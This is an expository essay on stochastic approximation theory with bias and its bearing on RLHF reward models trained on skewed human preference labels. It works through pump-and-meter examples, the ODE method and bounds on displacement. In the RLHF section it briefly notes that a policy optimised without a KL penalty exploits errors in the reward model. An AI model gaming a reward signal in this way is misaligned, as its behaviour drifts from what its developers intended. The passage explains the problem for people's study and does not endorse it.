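# Biased stochastic approximation and training on skewed human preference labels

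## Learning from noisy measurements and from preference labels

Stochastic approximation is the study of learning rules for finding a function's root or minimum through small repeated updates, each based on an imperfect measurement. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro started the subject in 1951, and most neural networks now learn by a descendant of their method, stochastic gradient descent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for training language models, and is much newer than stochastic approximation. People compare pairs of responses and record which one they prefer, and training pushes the model towards the kind of response they chose. Stochastic approximation is relevant because each recorded preference is an imperfect measurement. The classical theory covers measurements whose errors average to zero, but human preferences can also lean consistently in one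 direction, such as towards longer answers, and then the errors don't average to zero.

### Finding a root through noisy readings

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who can run an experiment at any chosen level θ and observe a random outcome y, whose average M(θ) rises with θ. The experimenter wants to find the level at which the average equals a given value c, but does not know M and sees only individual outcomes.

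One could run many experiments at one level, average them, move to another level and slowly chart the function. That spends most of the effort on levels far from the answer. Robbins and Monro had the experimenter move after every single outcome: up a little if the outcome fell below c, down a little if it came out above. In today's notation the rule is

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + α(n)·Y(n)

where Y(n) = c − y(n) is the nth measurement and α(n) is the step size, a positive number that the experimenter fixes in advance. The average of Y(n) at a given θ is the *mean update*, h(θ) = c − M(θ). The root θ* is the level where h(θ*) = 0.

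Suppose a technician wants the dial setting at which a pump delivers 10 litres a minute. The true flow is 2θ, so the answer is 5, but the technician knows neither fact and has a meter that is sometimes a litre high and sometimes a litre low. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and a first guess of 2, the search might go like this:

| n | Setting θ(n) | True flow | Meter reading | Y(n) | α(n) | Next setting |
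|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 13 | −3 | 1/2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 11 | 12 | −2 | 1/3 | 4.83 |
| 4 | 4.83 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1.33 | 1/4 | 5.17 |

The first step overshoots badly. By the fourth step, the setting is within 0.2 of the answer, even though every reading was wrong by a litre.

The shrinking steps matter, and they have to shrink at the right speed. Two conditions set the limits:

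Σ α(n) = ∞ and Σ α(n)² < ∞

The first condition allows the parameter to reach the root even from a distant starting point. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 2, so if no measurement exceeds 10 in magnitude, the parameter can never move more than 20 from its starting point. If the root is farther away than that, the parameter will never reach it.

The second condition, that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, stops the errors from piling up. *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms (Including Stochastic Gradient Descent)* (2007), a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives a quick way to see this. If the rule starts exactly at the root, only measurement error moves the parameter, and after n small steps the variance of its position is roughly the variance of one measurement times the sum of the squared step sizes. If that sum is finite, the part still to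 come shrinks toward zero. With α(n) = 1/n, the squared steps after the thousandth add up to about 0.001, so all the remaining errors together shift the parameter by only about 3% of the typical error in one measurement. The unsquared steps after the thousandth still add up to infinity. A constant step size fails the second condition, and the parameter keeps jittering forever.

The proof in the 1951 paper uses both conditions in one line of bookkeeping. Write D(n) for the expected squared distance between θ(n) and the root, and E for an expected value. Squaring the update rule gives

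D(n+1) = D(n) + 2α(n)·E[(θ(n) − θ*)·h(θ(n))] + α(n)²·E[Y(n)²]

The last term is the error that noise adds at each step. Robbins and Monro assumed bounded outcomes, so the total added error is finite when the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The middle term is the pull towards the root. It is never positive, because h is negative above the root and positive below it. Since D(n) cannot fall below zero, the total pull must also be finite. But if the parameter stayed away from the root, the pull would persist, and step sizes with an infinite sum would make its total infinite. So D(n) must go to zero. (Robbins and Monro used a more elaborate form of the first condition, which implies the simple one.) The theorem holds for any starting point, provided M never decreases and has a positive slope at the root.

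The measurement error drops out of the middle term because we assume its average is zero whatever the current value of θ(n). An error with a non-zero average would remain in the term.

Even very crude measurements can satisfy these conditions. Robbins and Monro applied their rule to data of the kind found in bioassay, where each trial records only whether a subject responds to a dose (1) or does not (0). The experimenter wants the dose at which a given fraction of subjects would respond. The rule still converges to that dose, and the only assumption it requires about the shape of the response curve is that the curve rises through that point.

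### From preference labels to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also learns from binary labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps in the standard recipe, which OpenAI's InstructGPT model established in 2022. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then collect human preferences and fit a second model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the second model scores its responses more highly. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It is used for qualities that nobody can write down as a test, such as tone, tact and helpfulness.

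The training data consist of *preference labels*. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and records which is better. Sometimes raters rank more than two responses. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs.

A label orders two responses, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. The usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*, an assumption about how comparisons come about. It gives every response a reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that a rater prefers the first response at

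P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the first response's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, raters choose each response half the time. If they differ by 1, raters choose the better response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that no number of comparisons can reveal whether the same amount has been added to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt.

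The *reward model* is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. For each label, this means lowering the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

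Then comes the language model proper. In reinforcement learning its name is the *policy*, written π, since it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the policy at the start of this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from it. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximize its scores without a penalty ends up exploiting its errors. A smaller KL coefficient β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from π_ref to increase reward.

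Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant, skips the separate reward model. For any reward, an exact formula gives the best policy under the KL penalty, and inverting this formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss allows the policy to be trained directly on the preference labels.

### A preference label as a measurement

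The Elo rating system, long used in chess, is an example of learning from both noisy measurements and preference labels. It gives each player a rating, predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings, and adjusts the ratings after the game. If y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p is the predicted probability of a win, the player's rating changes by K·(y − p), where K is a constant; *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) gives its value as 32. With this value, a player with a predicted chance of 75% gains 8 points for winning and loses 24 for losing. If the player wins three games in four, the gains and losses cancel on average, so the rating has no tendency to rise or fall. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, notes that the Elo update is stochastic gradient descent with a fixed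 step size on the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

Put responses in place of players and raters' choices in place of games, and the same arithmetic trains a reward model. Take the simplest possible case, a single pair of responses that many raters compare, and let θ be the model's estimate of the reward gap. One gradient step on one label y is

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + α(n)·(y(n) − σ(θ(n)))

which is the Robbins–Monro rule with Y(n) = y(n) − σ(θ(n)). The label is the reading and the model's current prediction plays the part of the level to match. A real reward model has a great many parameters and sees a different pair at nearly every step, so the update multiplies the same difference by the gradient of the predicted gap, the direction in which the parameters must move to widen it. The label still enters only through y − σ. DPO takes the same kind of step on the policy itself. In the full pipeline the policy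 stage is a stochastic approximation too, but there the measurements are reward-model scores for sampled responses. Raters influence them only through what the reward model has already absorbed.

If a preference label is a measurement, it measures the *target probability*, p, which is the probability that one response would be preferred under the judgement the designer wants to learn from. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the usual assumption is that a stable target of this kind exists and every label is a noisy sample of it. Under this assumption, two raters who disagree are like two readings from an unsteady meter, and enough labels will recover the target.

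Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, consider it a reasonable approximation to treat labels as noisy measurements of a preference when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one plausibly meet these conditions. On contested questions of value, they argue, some raters have no settled preference to report, and in the two datasets they examined, inconsistent answers shifted in a particular direction rather than at random.

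So the error in a measurement has two parts, and the theory treats them very differently. The *noise* is the part whose average, given everything that has happened so far, is zero. The *bias* is the part that does not average to zero, written b(θ) because it may depend on where the parameter currently is. A measurement is then

Y(n) = h(θ(n)) + b(θ(n)) + noise

For preference labels, the bias comes from the *skew* δ, a consistent gap between the probability that raters prefer a response and the target probability p. If raters choose the first response with probability p + δ, then in the single-pair case h(θ) = p − σ(θ) and b(θ) = δ.

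Whether labels are skewed therefore depends on what the designer wants to learn from them as well as on the raters. If raters favour confident answers, their labels are skewed for a designer who wants accuracy but may be sound for one who wants to know what users enjoy. We can't tell from the labels alone whether they are skewed.

Skew also doesn't stand out in individual labels. Suppose the target probability is 0.70 and raters choose the first response with probability 0.75, so the skew is 0.05. Each label is a 1 or a 0, so it differs from the raters' own average by 0.25 or 0.75, and this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.43. That is nearly nine times the skew, so anyone looking at a handful of labels would see only that raters disagree.

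Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stress among raters can skew their labels. Their statistical point does not depend on this hypothesis. Independent errors centred on the target average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction can remain however many labels are combined. The technician's meter has the same problem if it always reads exactly one litre high. Its readings contain no noise, yet the updates reach zero at a setting of 4.5, where the pump delivers 9 litres and the meter shows 10. For a reward model trained on labels skewed in one direction, the questions are where learning settles, how far that is from the target, and what happens to a policy that is then optimised against the model.

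## Why averaging removes noise but leaves bias

In the technician's pump example, the target flow is 10 litres a minute and the true flow is 2θ, so the mean update is h(θ) = 10 − 2θ, or −2(θ − 5). If a new meter has random error and also reads 0.6 litres low on average, each update is too large by 0.6 on average, so b(θ) = 0.6 at every setting. The mean update and the bias cancel where −2(θ − 5) + 0.6 = 0, which gives θ = 5.3. At that setting the pump delivers 10.6 litres a minute, but the meter reads 10 on average.

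With step sizes of 1/n, this example is simple enough to solve outright. After n steps, for any n from 2 upwards, the setting is

θ(n+1) = 5 + Σ w(k)·(0.6 + noise(k)), with w(k) = (k − 1)/(n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the steps k = 1 to n. The starting point has already dropped out. The weights add up to exactly 1/2 however long the run, so the bias always contributes 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3. The noise gets the same weights, but its positive and negative values largely cancel, and its contribution has a standard deviation of about s/√(3n), where s is the standard deviation of the noise in one reading. If s is 1, the setting is typically within about 0.018 of 5.3 after 1,000 steps. If s is 10, that takes 100,000 steps. A noisier meter costs the technician time, but the search ends at 5.3 with either meter.

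Very few learning rules have a formula like this. The ODE method leads to the same conclusion without one, by comparing the rule with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which gives how fast a quantity changes at each moment.

### Turning steps into a path

The general update is

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + α(n)·[h(θ(n)) + b(θ(n)) + noise]

Without the noise, this is Euler's method for solving dθ/dt = h(θ) + b(θ). Each step computes the current rate of change and follows it for a short time α(n), so the step size acts as elapsed time.

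This suggests a clock that advances by α(n) at each step instead of by 1. *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms* (Ljung, 1976) calls this clock's time "fictitious time". With step sizes of 1/n, the first thousand steps take about 7.5 units of clock time and the first million only about 14.4. Clock time grows more and more slowly, but without limit, because the step sizes have an infinite sum. Plotting each θ(n) against its clock time and joining the points with straight lines gives a continuous path, which we can compare with a solution of the differential equation.

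Over a fixed stretch of clock time, say one unit, the path moves by the sum of the terms α·(h + b) plus the sum of the terms α·noise. As the run goes on, each unit of clock time contains more and more steps, and the two kinds of error behave very differently. For the pump:

| Unit starts at step | Steps in the unit | Push from the bias | Typical push from the noise, s = 1 | Typical push from the noise, s = 10 |
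|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 172 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | about 17,000 | 0.6 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.7 million | 0.6 | 0.0008 | 0.008 |

The push from the bias is 0.6 times the elapsed clock time. Every stretch lasts 1 unit of clock time, so this push stays the same. The variance of the push from the noise is the noise variance times the sum of the squared step sizes. That sum goes to zero over later stretches, so the push from the noise shrinks.

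The proof requires the total noise to stay small throughout the stretch, not just to cancel by the end. Doob's inequality, a standard result about running totals of zero-mean errors, shows that the mean square of the largest total along the way is at most four times the mean square of the final total.

The last step is to show that small disturbances lead to small deviations. Start an exact solution of the differential equation at the path's current position and let both run for a time T. Leftover noise and the jerkiness of finite steps push them apart by some small amount r. Once there is a gap, h + b takes slightly different values at the two positions, which may widen it further. If h + b changes by at most L for each unit of θ, the gap g(s) after time s obeys

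g(s) ≤ r + L·∫₀ˢ g(u) du

Gronwall's inequality turns this into g(s) ≤ r·e^(Ls), so the gap grows at most exponentially, at rate L. For the pump, L is 2, so over one unit of time the gap is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times r. The bound is loose because the pump's mean update closes gaps, and Gronwall's inequality doesn't account for direction. But T and L are fixed, so the bound shrinks to zero with r, and the path follows the equation ever more closely.

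The bias b(θ) appears in both the learning rule and the differential equation, so it cancels when the two are compared and does not contribute to r. The path therefore follows dθ/dt = h(θ) + b(θ) rather than dθ/dt = h(θ).

The factor e^(LT) grows quickly with T, so no single comparison can run forever. Instead, restart it after every unit of clock time. In one unit, the exact solution for the pump,

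θ(t) = 5.3 + (θ(0) − 5.3)·e^(−2t)

covers 86% of its distance to 5.3. If the path starts a unit at distance d from 5.3, it ends the unit at a distance of at most 0.14d plus the tracking error. The tracking errors go to zero, and so the distance does too. For problems with one strongly attracting equilibrium, Katselis (2026), in *Occupation Measures in the ODE Method*, gives a rate. Under some further conditions, the expected squared distance is at most a term that shrinks exponentially in clock time plus a term proportional to the current step size.

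Often we know only an upper bound ε on the size of the bias, not the function b(θ) itself. *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* (Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar, 2026) handles this case by replacing the equation with a differential inclusion, which allows any rate of change within ε of h(θ) at each point. The learning rule then tracks the solutions of the inclusion, even if the bias does not fade.

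### Where the path can end

The method grew out of simulations in which self-learning classifiers sometimes converged and sometimes diverged. Ljung (1986) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he noticed this as a new PhD student in Lund in 1970. Whether the classifiers converged depended on how a certain function changed sign around the expected convergence point. For the pump, h is positive below 5 and negative above it, so it pushes the setting back toward 5 from both sides. With the signs reversed, it would push the setting away from 5.

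Ljung's theory, published in full in 1977, covered algorithms whose observations depend on their own earlier estimates, as when a controller learns from data that its previous settings helped to produce. He also proved that if the noise acts in every direction, the parameter can converge only to a stable equilibrium of the differential equation. The 2025 lecture notes *Stochastic approximation* illustrate this with an urn to which balls are added one at a time. The chance that the next ball is red, p(θ), depends on the fraction θ that are already red, and the mean update is p(θ) − θ. If p(θ) is above θ whenever more than half the balls are red, and below θ whenever fewer than half are, an even split is an unstable equilibrium. The urn fills up with one colour, which depends on the random early draws. A small bias towards red would lower the tipping point, so the urn would fill up with red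 more often.

In a 1978 book, Harold Kushner and Dean Clark gave a lemma that requires only one thing of the noise, that its weighted sum over any fixed stretch of clock time goes to zero, as it does in the table above. The rest of the argument concerns the dynamics and involves no probability. If the path keeps returning to a bounded region from which the equation's solutions flow to a stable equilibrium, the path converges to that equilibrium. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, describe the noise condition as the weakest under which one can prove convergence with probability one.

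The parameter could still grow without bound. Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn found a test for this in 2000, which *Stochastic approximation* also sets out. The test takes the mean update h and finds the limit of h(rθ)/r as r grows. If every solution of the differential equation defined by that limit goes to zero, the parameter stays bounded. For the pump, the limit is −2θ, because the bias contributes only 0.6/r, which vanishes. A constant bias can therefore move the pump's resting point but can't make the setting grow without bound.

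Borkar also studied the probability of "lock-in", the chance that a path already near a stable equilibrium will converge to it rather than escape to another. With step sizes of 1/n, a bound in his 2008 book limits the chance of escape after step n₀ to at most order 1/n₀. Thoppe and Borkar (2019), in *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev's Formula*, improved this to roughly e^(−C√n₀), for some constant C, provided very large errors are rare enough. They replaced Gronwall's inequality with Alekseev's formula, which accounts for the pull towards the equilibrium. Their result also doesn't require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum.

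All of this concerns paths that settle at a point. Benaïm (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, asked where the path can go if we assume nothing about how the equation behaves. His answer uses chain-recurrent points. A point is chain-recurrent if you can leave it and return by repeatedly following the differential equation for a while and then making a tiny jump, however small the jumps have to be and however long you have to wait between them. Benaïm describes these as points that would look periodic to someone who could measure positions only to finite accuracy.

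His example is a point that moves around a circle, always in the same direction, with two places where its speed falls to zero. An exact solution gets stuck at one of them, but a tiny jump is enough to carry the point past it and on towards the other, so every point on the circle is chain-recurrent. The noise in a learning rule can cause such jumps.

Benaïm proved that the points a bounded path keeps returning to form a connected set of chain-recurrent points, with the chains staying inside the set. This is the best possible result under Kushner and Clark's assumptions, since every such set is the limit set of some path that satisfies them. *Asymptotic pseudotrajectories and chain recurrent flows, with applications* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1996) named the tracking property and gave it a general framework. A path is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory if, over stretches of any fixed length, it follows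 the equation more and more closely as time goes on.

If h is the downhill direction of a loss function with isolated stationary points, the theorem implies that the parameter converges to one of them. It can't circle forever, because the loss falls along every solution, and a path that keeps going down can't return to where it started. A bias can destroy this guarantee, because h + b need not be the downhill direction of any function. For example, if the lowest points of a loss form a circular valley of radius 1, and a bias of size 1 always points along the valley, the parameter circles forever, taking 2π units of clock time per lap. With step sizes of 1/n, each lap takes more than 500 times as many steps as the whole run before it, so anyone watching the parameter late in the run would probably conclude that it had converged.

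### How far the equilibrium moves

When the parameter does settle, a short calculation gives the approximate displacement. Let θ* be the root of h and θ* + d the equilibrium with bias. Let J be the Jacobian of h at θ*, the matrix of its partial derivatives, which in one dimension is just the slope. For a small displacement, h(θ* + d) is approximately J·d, because h(θ*) is zero. At the new equilibrium the mean update and the bias add up to zero, so J·d + b ≈ 0 and

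d ≈ −J⁻¹b

For the pump, J is −2, so d = 0.6/2 = 0.3. This value is exact because h is a straight line. If the slope were a tenth as steep, with h(θ) = −0.2(θ − 5), the same bias would move the equilibrium by 3, to a setting of 8. The shift would be larger because the parameter would have to move farther from 5 before the weaker pull balanced the bias.

The flow would still be only 0.6 litres above target, though. Low curvature magnifies the error in the parameter but not the error in the measured quantity, because J·d is approximately −b whatever J is. Whether the larger displacement matters depends on how the parameter is used later.

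With several parameters, the displacement can point in a different direction from the bias. Suppose the curvature is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A bias of 0.6 in each direction moves the equilibrium by 0.3 in the first and by 6 in the second. Even if the bias in the first direction were ten times as strong, the equilibrium would move by only 3 in that direction, half as far as in the second. If h is the negative gradient of a loss, these curvatures are those of the loss surface, so a bias of a given size moves the parameters farthest along the flattest directions.

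*Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (2026) contains a theorem of the same form. If the lasting bias has size at most ε and the pull towards the target is at least μ per unit of distance, the parameter ends up within ε/μ of the target. The pump ends up exactly at this limit, 0.6/2 = 0.3 from its target.

The first-order rule assumes that h is close to a straight line over the distance moved, and it fails if the slope of h at the root is zero. With h(θ) = −(θ − 5)³, a bias of only 0.001 moves the equilibrium by 0.1, which is 100 times the size of the bias. The rule also assumes that the bias is constant near the root. If the bias changes with θ, its slope must be added to J. For example, a bias of 0.6 + 0.2(θ − 5) cancels a tenth of the pump's pull, so the displacement is 0.6/1.8, or about 0.33, instead of 0.3.

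Neither J nor b contains the noise variance, which is why the pump settles at 5.3 with any meter that is 0.6 litres low. (If the step size never shrinks, the noise can shift the average position in a nonlinear problem by an amount of the order of the step size, as *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) shows.)

But averaging removes noise only if the noise enters the update unaltered. Suppose the technician's meter has no bias, and the noise in Y(n) is −1 nine times out of ten and +9 otherwise, so its average is zero. The technician uses only the sign of Y(n), turning the dial up by α(n) if it is positive and down by α(n) if it is negative. At any setting a little above 4.5, h is a little below 1, so Y(n) is negative nine times out of ten and the dial drifts down. Below 4.5, h is more than 1, so Y(n) is always positive and the dial goes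 up. The search settles at 4.5 because taking the sign turns the noise into bias, even though the readings themselves are unbiased.

Some neural network optimisers do something similar. Muon, for example, keeps the directions in a matrix of gradients but makes them all equally strong. *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* bounds the error in Muon's average update by two terms, one for the bias of the gradient estimate and one for its variance. So a gradient error that averages to zero can still leave an error in Muon's average update.

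### Bias that fades and errors that come in runs

Some biases disappear during the run. In 1952, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz adapted stochastic approximation to find the maximum of a function when the experimenter can measure only its height and has to estimate the slope from two measurements a short distance apart. For example, the function −(θ − 5)² has slope −2(θ − 5), the same as the pump's mean update. The experimenter measures the height at θ and at θ − c, subtracts the second from the first and divides by c. The average result is −2(θ − 5) + c, so the estimate has a bias of c. If c is always 0.6, the search settles at 5.3 once more, because the heights at 5.3 and 4.7 are equal on average and the estimated slope there averages zero.

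Kiefer and Wolfowitz shrank the gap as the run went on, so the bias goes to zero and the search reaches 5. (They also measured on both sides of θ, which makes the bias smaller.) But dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in the two measurements. The step sizes α(n) therefore have to fall fast enough, relative to the gap c(n), for the squares of α(n)/c(n) to have a finite sum. Steps of 1/n with a gap of 1/n^(1/4) satisfy this.

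Benaïm's theorem holds however slowly the bias shrinks, as long as it goes to zero. If the pump's bias were 0.6/√n instead of 0.6, the displacement after n steps would be about 0.4/√n, or 0.04 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 10,000.

Fixing a bias partway through a run also works, but slowly. Suppose the technician recalibrates the meter after 1,000 readings, and all later readings are unbiased. By reading 2,000 the average displacement is still 0.075, a quarter of its value at recalibration, and it falls to 0.003 only by reading 10,000. The later steps are small, so it takes many of them to undo the effect of the earlier ones.

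Paul and colleagues point out that most earlier analyses of biased learning rules assumed that the bias fades, and they give two reasons not to rely on this. Making the bias fade can slow learning, and in some settings the designer can't control the bias, for instance when some participants in a distributed system send misleading updates. The second reason applies to skewed preference labels. A trainer can shrink the gap in a finite difference to reduce its bias, but if raters favour longer answers, reducing the step size doesn't change that preference.

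Errors that are correlated over time are easy to mistake for bias. Suppose a meter drifts with the temperature, reading high for an hour and then low for an hour. The sign of the next error can be predicted from the last few readings, so the error isn't noise in the strict sense of having zero average given the past. It still averages to zero over a few days, although it looks exactly like a bias over a few minutes.

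The ODE method depends on how the errors average over the long run. Each unit of clock time contains more readings than the one before, so eventually a unit lasts much longer than the meter's drift, and the high and low readings within it cancel, leaving the equilibrium unchanged. They cancel more slowly than independent errors would. If each error carries over 90% of the previous one plus a fresh random part, the variance of the total is about 19 times that of independent errors of the same size, so the technician needs about 19 times as many readings for the same precision.

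Ljung's analysis already allowed for observations that depend on one another over time, and Benaïm's covers inputs whose dependence fades quickly enough. *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for errors driven by a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. In all three, the differential equation uses the long-run average of the update, so any error that remains in that average acts as bias.

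A single source of error can therefore contribute both bias and noise. For example, raters might judge fairly in the morning but get tired and choose the longer answer 10 percentage points too often in the afternoon. If half the labels come from each part of the day, the long-run average is a bias of 5 percentage points towards longer answers. The error is 5 points below that average in the morning and 5 points above it in the afternoon. These correlated deviations average out over enough days, but the 5-point bias remains.

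## How far a bounded bias can move the limit

Using the displacement rule, d ≈ −J⁻¹b, requires knowing the bias b and the slope J of the mean update near the root. Someone training a large model on human labels probably knows neither, but may be able to bound the size of the bias. Given such a bound, several theorems bound how far the parameter can end up from its target.

None of them can guarantee that the parameter reaches the target exactly, because a lasting bias moves the equilibrium, as it did for the pump. In an example from *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods*, the parameter starts exactly on the target and there is no noise, but a constant error still draws it away. We can therefore at most guarantee that the parameter reaches a neighbourhood of the target, whose size depends on the size of the bias.

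### Bounds for three kinds of loss function

Tadić and Doucet proved bounds of this kind for rules that reduce a loss f by following its gradient ∇f downhill. The mean update is then h(θ) = −∇f(θ), and the rule is

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + α(n)·[−∇f(θ(n)) + b(n) + noise(n)]

Their theorem has four assumptions besides the smoothness of f:

- The step sizes go to zero and have an infinite sum.
- The noise satisfies Kushner and Clark's condition, so it averages out.
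- The bias stays bounded. Its long-run size, the smallest level that it eventually stays below or approaches, is η. The bias may be random and may depend on the whole history of the run.
- The parameter eventually stays inside some bounded region Q.

The loss can have many minima and saddle points. Tadić and Doucet note that earlier results covered only losses with a single valley, or runs that stayed in the basin of a stable attractor.

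The bounds hold with probability one, and they get stronger as f gets smoother. Here d is the number of parameters, and a stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero, including minima, maxima and saddle points.

| Smoothness of the loss | Bounds in the limit |
|---|---|
| The gradient is Lipschitz on bounded regions | Distance to the chain-recurrent points at most ψ(η), where ψ(η) goes to zero with η |
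| f has p derivatives, with p > d | Gradient at most K·η^(q/2), and loss varying by at most K·η^q, where q = (p − d)/(p − 1) |
| f is analytic | Gradient at most L·η^(1/2), loss within L·η of its value at some stationary point, and distance to the stationary points at most L·η^r, where r is between 0 and 1 |

In the first case, the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The theorem then guarantees that a small bias causes a small error, but gives no formula for how small. The error is also measured as the distance to the chain-recurrent points, some of which may not be stationary. In three or more dimensions, a loss can be rough enough to have a continuous curve of stationary points along which its value changes. The gradient is zero along such a curve, so tiny jumps can carry the parameter from the low end to the high end. The parameter can then descend ordinary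 slopes back to the low end and start again. Every point on that loop is chain-recurrent, including the points on the slopes, which are not stationary.

More derivatives rule this out. If f has p derivatives, then by Yomdin's theorem, a result from differential geometry, the loss values at points where the gradient is at most ε cover a total length of at most a constant times ε^q. The bounds in the second row follow from this, but they can be very weak. With 10 parameters and 11 derivatives, q is 1/10, so a bias of 0.001 gives a gradient bound of 0.71·K. With 19 derivatives, q is 1/2 and the bound is 0.18·K. For a model with a billion parameters, f needs more than a billion derivatives for these bounds to apply. Many common functions meet this requirement because they have derivatives of every order. For them, q can be as close to 1 as we like, although K may change with p.

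An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and the logistic function σ in the Bradley–Terry model are analytic. For analytic functions, the Łojasiewicz inequality bounds the distance to the nearest stationary point by a constant times a power of the gradient's norm, so a bound on the gradient also limits how far the parameter can be from a stationary point.

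### Where the square root comes from

If the parameter and the bias both converge, the gradient at the limit has exactly the size of the limiting bias, because the two cancel. The theorem's bound, of order η^(1/2), is much larger than this when η is small, because it also has to cover parameters that never converge.

The proof shows that, late in the run, the loss can rise only through levels that include a point with a gradient of order η or less. At any other level, every point has a gradient well above η, which outweighs the bias and stops the loss from rising further. For an analytic loss, the levels it can rise through have a total length of order η, so the loss can't keep rising and falling by more than that.

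Suppose the parameter keeps returning to places where the gradient has size φ, where φ is at least twice the bias. The gradient can't change abruptly, so on each return the parameter moves some distance down a slope of about φ, and the loss falls by at least a constant times φ². The loss can't fall by more than the range over which it varies, so φ² is at most of order η, and φ at most of order η^(1/2).

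If the floor of the circular valley of radius 1 is no longer level, the gradient can exceed the bias on every lap. Suppose the floor rises with a slope of 0.009 for most of a lap, climbing about 0.05, and then drops back over a short stretch. A bias of 0.01 along the valley is just enough to push the parameter up the gentle part. If the curvature along the floor is at most 1, the slope of the drop can reach about 0.22, which is 22 times the size of the bias.

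The bound on the loss is tighter because the parameter must keep returning to points where the gradient's size is close to η or smaller. Otherwise the loss would fall without limit, which is impossible in a bounded region. At those points the loss is within order η of its value at a stationary point, and it stays within order η of that value afterward.

Tadić and Doucet applied the theorem to a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates a gradient from costs and the actions that came before them. The method multiplies an action's weight by a factor λ, less than 1, at each later time step, which makes the estimate less noisy but adds a bias of order 1 − λ. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bias by a factor of about 10 and the bound on the gradient by a factor of about 3. To their knowledge, no earlier result had guaranteed even that the error goes to zero as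 λ approaches 1.

### Flat minima and lost minima

The pump satisfies a simpler bound, in which the displacement is at most a constant (here 1/2) times the bias. Two examples show why such a bound can't hold in general.

The first is a loss with a flat minimum, f(θ) = θ⁴/4. Its gradient is θ³, so a constant bias b moves the equilibrium from 0 to the cube root of b. As in the earlier cubic example, a bias of 0.001 moves it by 0.1, or 100 times the bias. A bias of 0.000001 is 1,000 times smaller but moves it by 0.01, which is only 10 times less and is 10,000 times the bias. The ratio grows without limit as the bias shrinks, so no constant multiple of the bias bounds the displacement for every b.

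At θ = 0.1, though, the loss is only 0.000025 above its minimum. Near a flat minimum, the parameter can move a long way while the loss stays nearly the same, so the theorem bounds the two separately.

The exponent is 1/3 here, and flatter minima have smaller exponents. For θ¹⁰/10 it is 1/9, and a bias of 0.001 moves the equilibrium by 0.46. Functions that are infinitely differentiable but not analytic can be flatter than any power of θ, such as e^(−1/θ²) with the value 0 at θ = 0. A bias of 0.001 moves the equilibrium of this function by about 0.30, and a bias one-thousandth as large still moves it by 0.23. The second row of the table therefore has no bound on distance of the form L·η^r.

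In the second example, the displacement jumps when the bias passes a threshold. The loss f(θ) = θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 has two minima, at −1 and 1, with a hump between them at 0. Suppose the parameter starts at −1 and a constant bias pushes it to the right. The pull back towards −1 grows as the parameter moves, up to a maximum of 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385 at θ = −1/√3 ≈ −0.577. A bias stronger than that can push the parameter over the hump to the other minimum's side.

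| Bias | Where the parameter settles | Displacement from −1 | Displacement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.946 | 0.054 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.786 | 0.214 | 0.15 |
| 0.38 | −0.630 | 0.370 | 0.19 |
| 0.39 | 1.156 | 2.156 | 0.195 |

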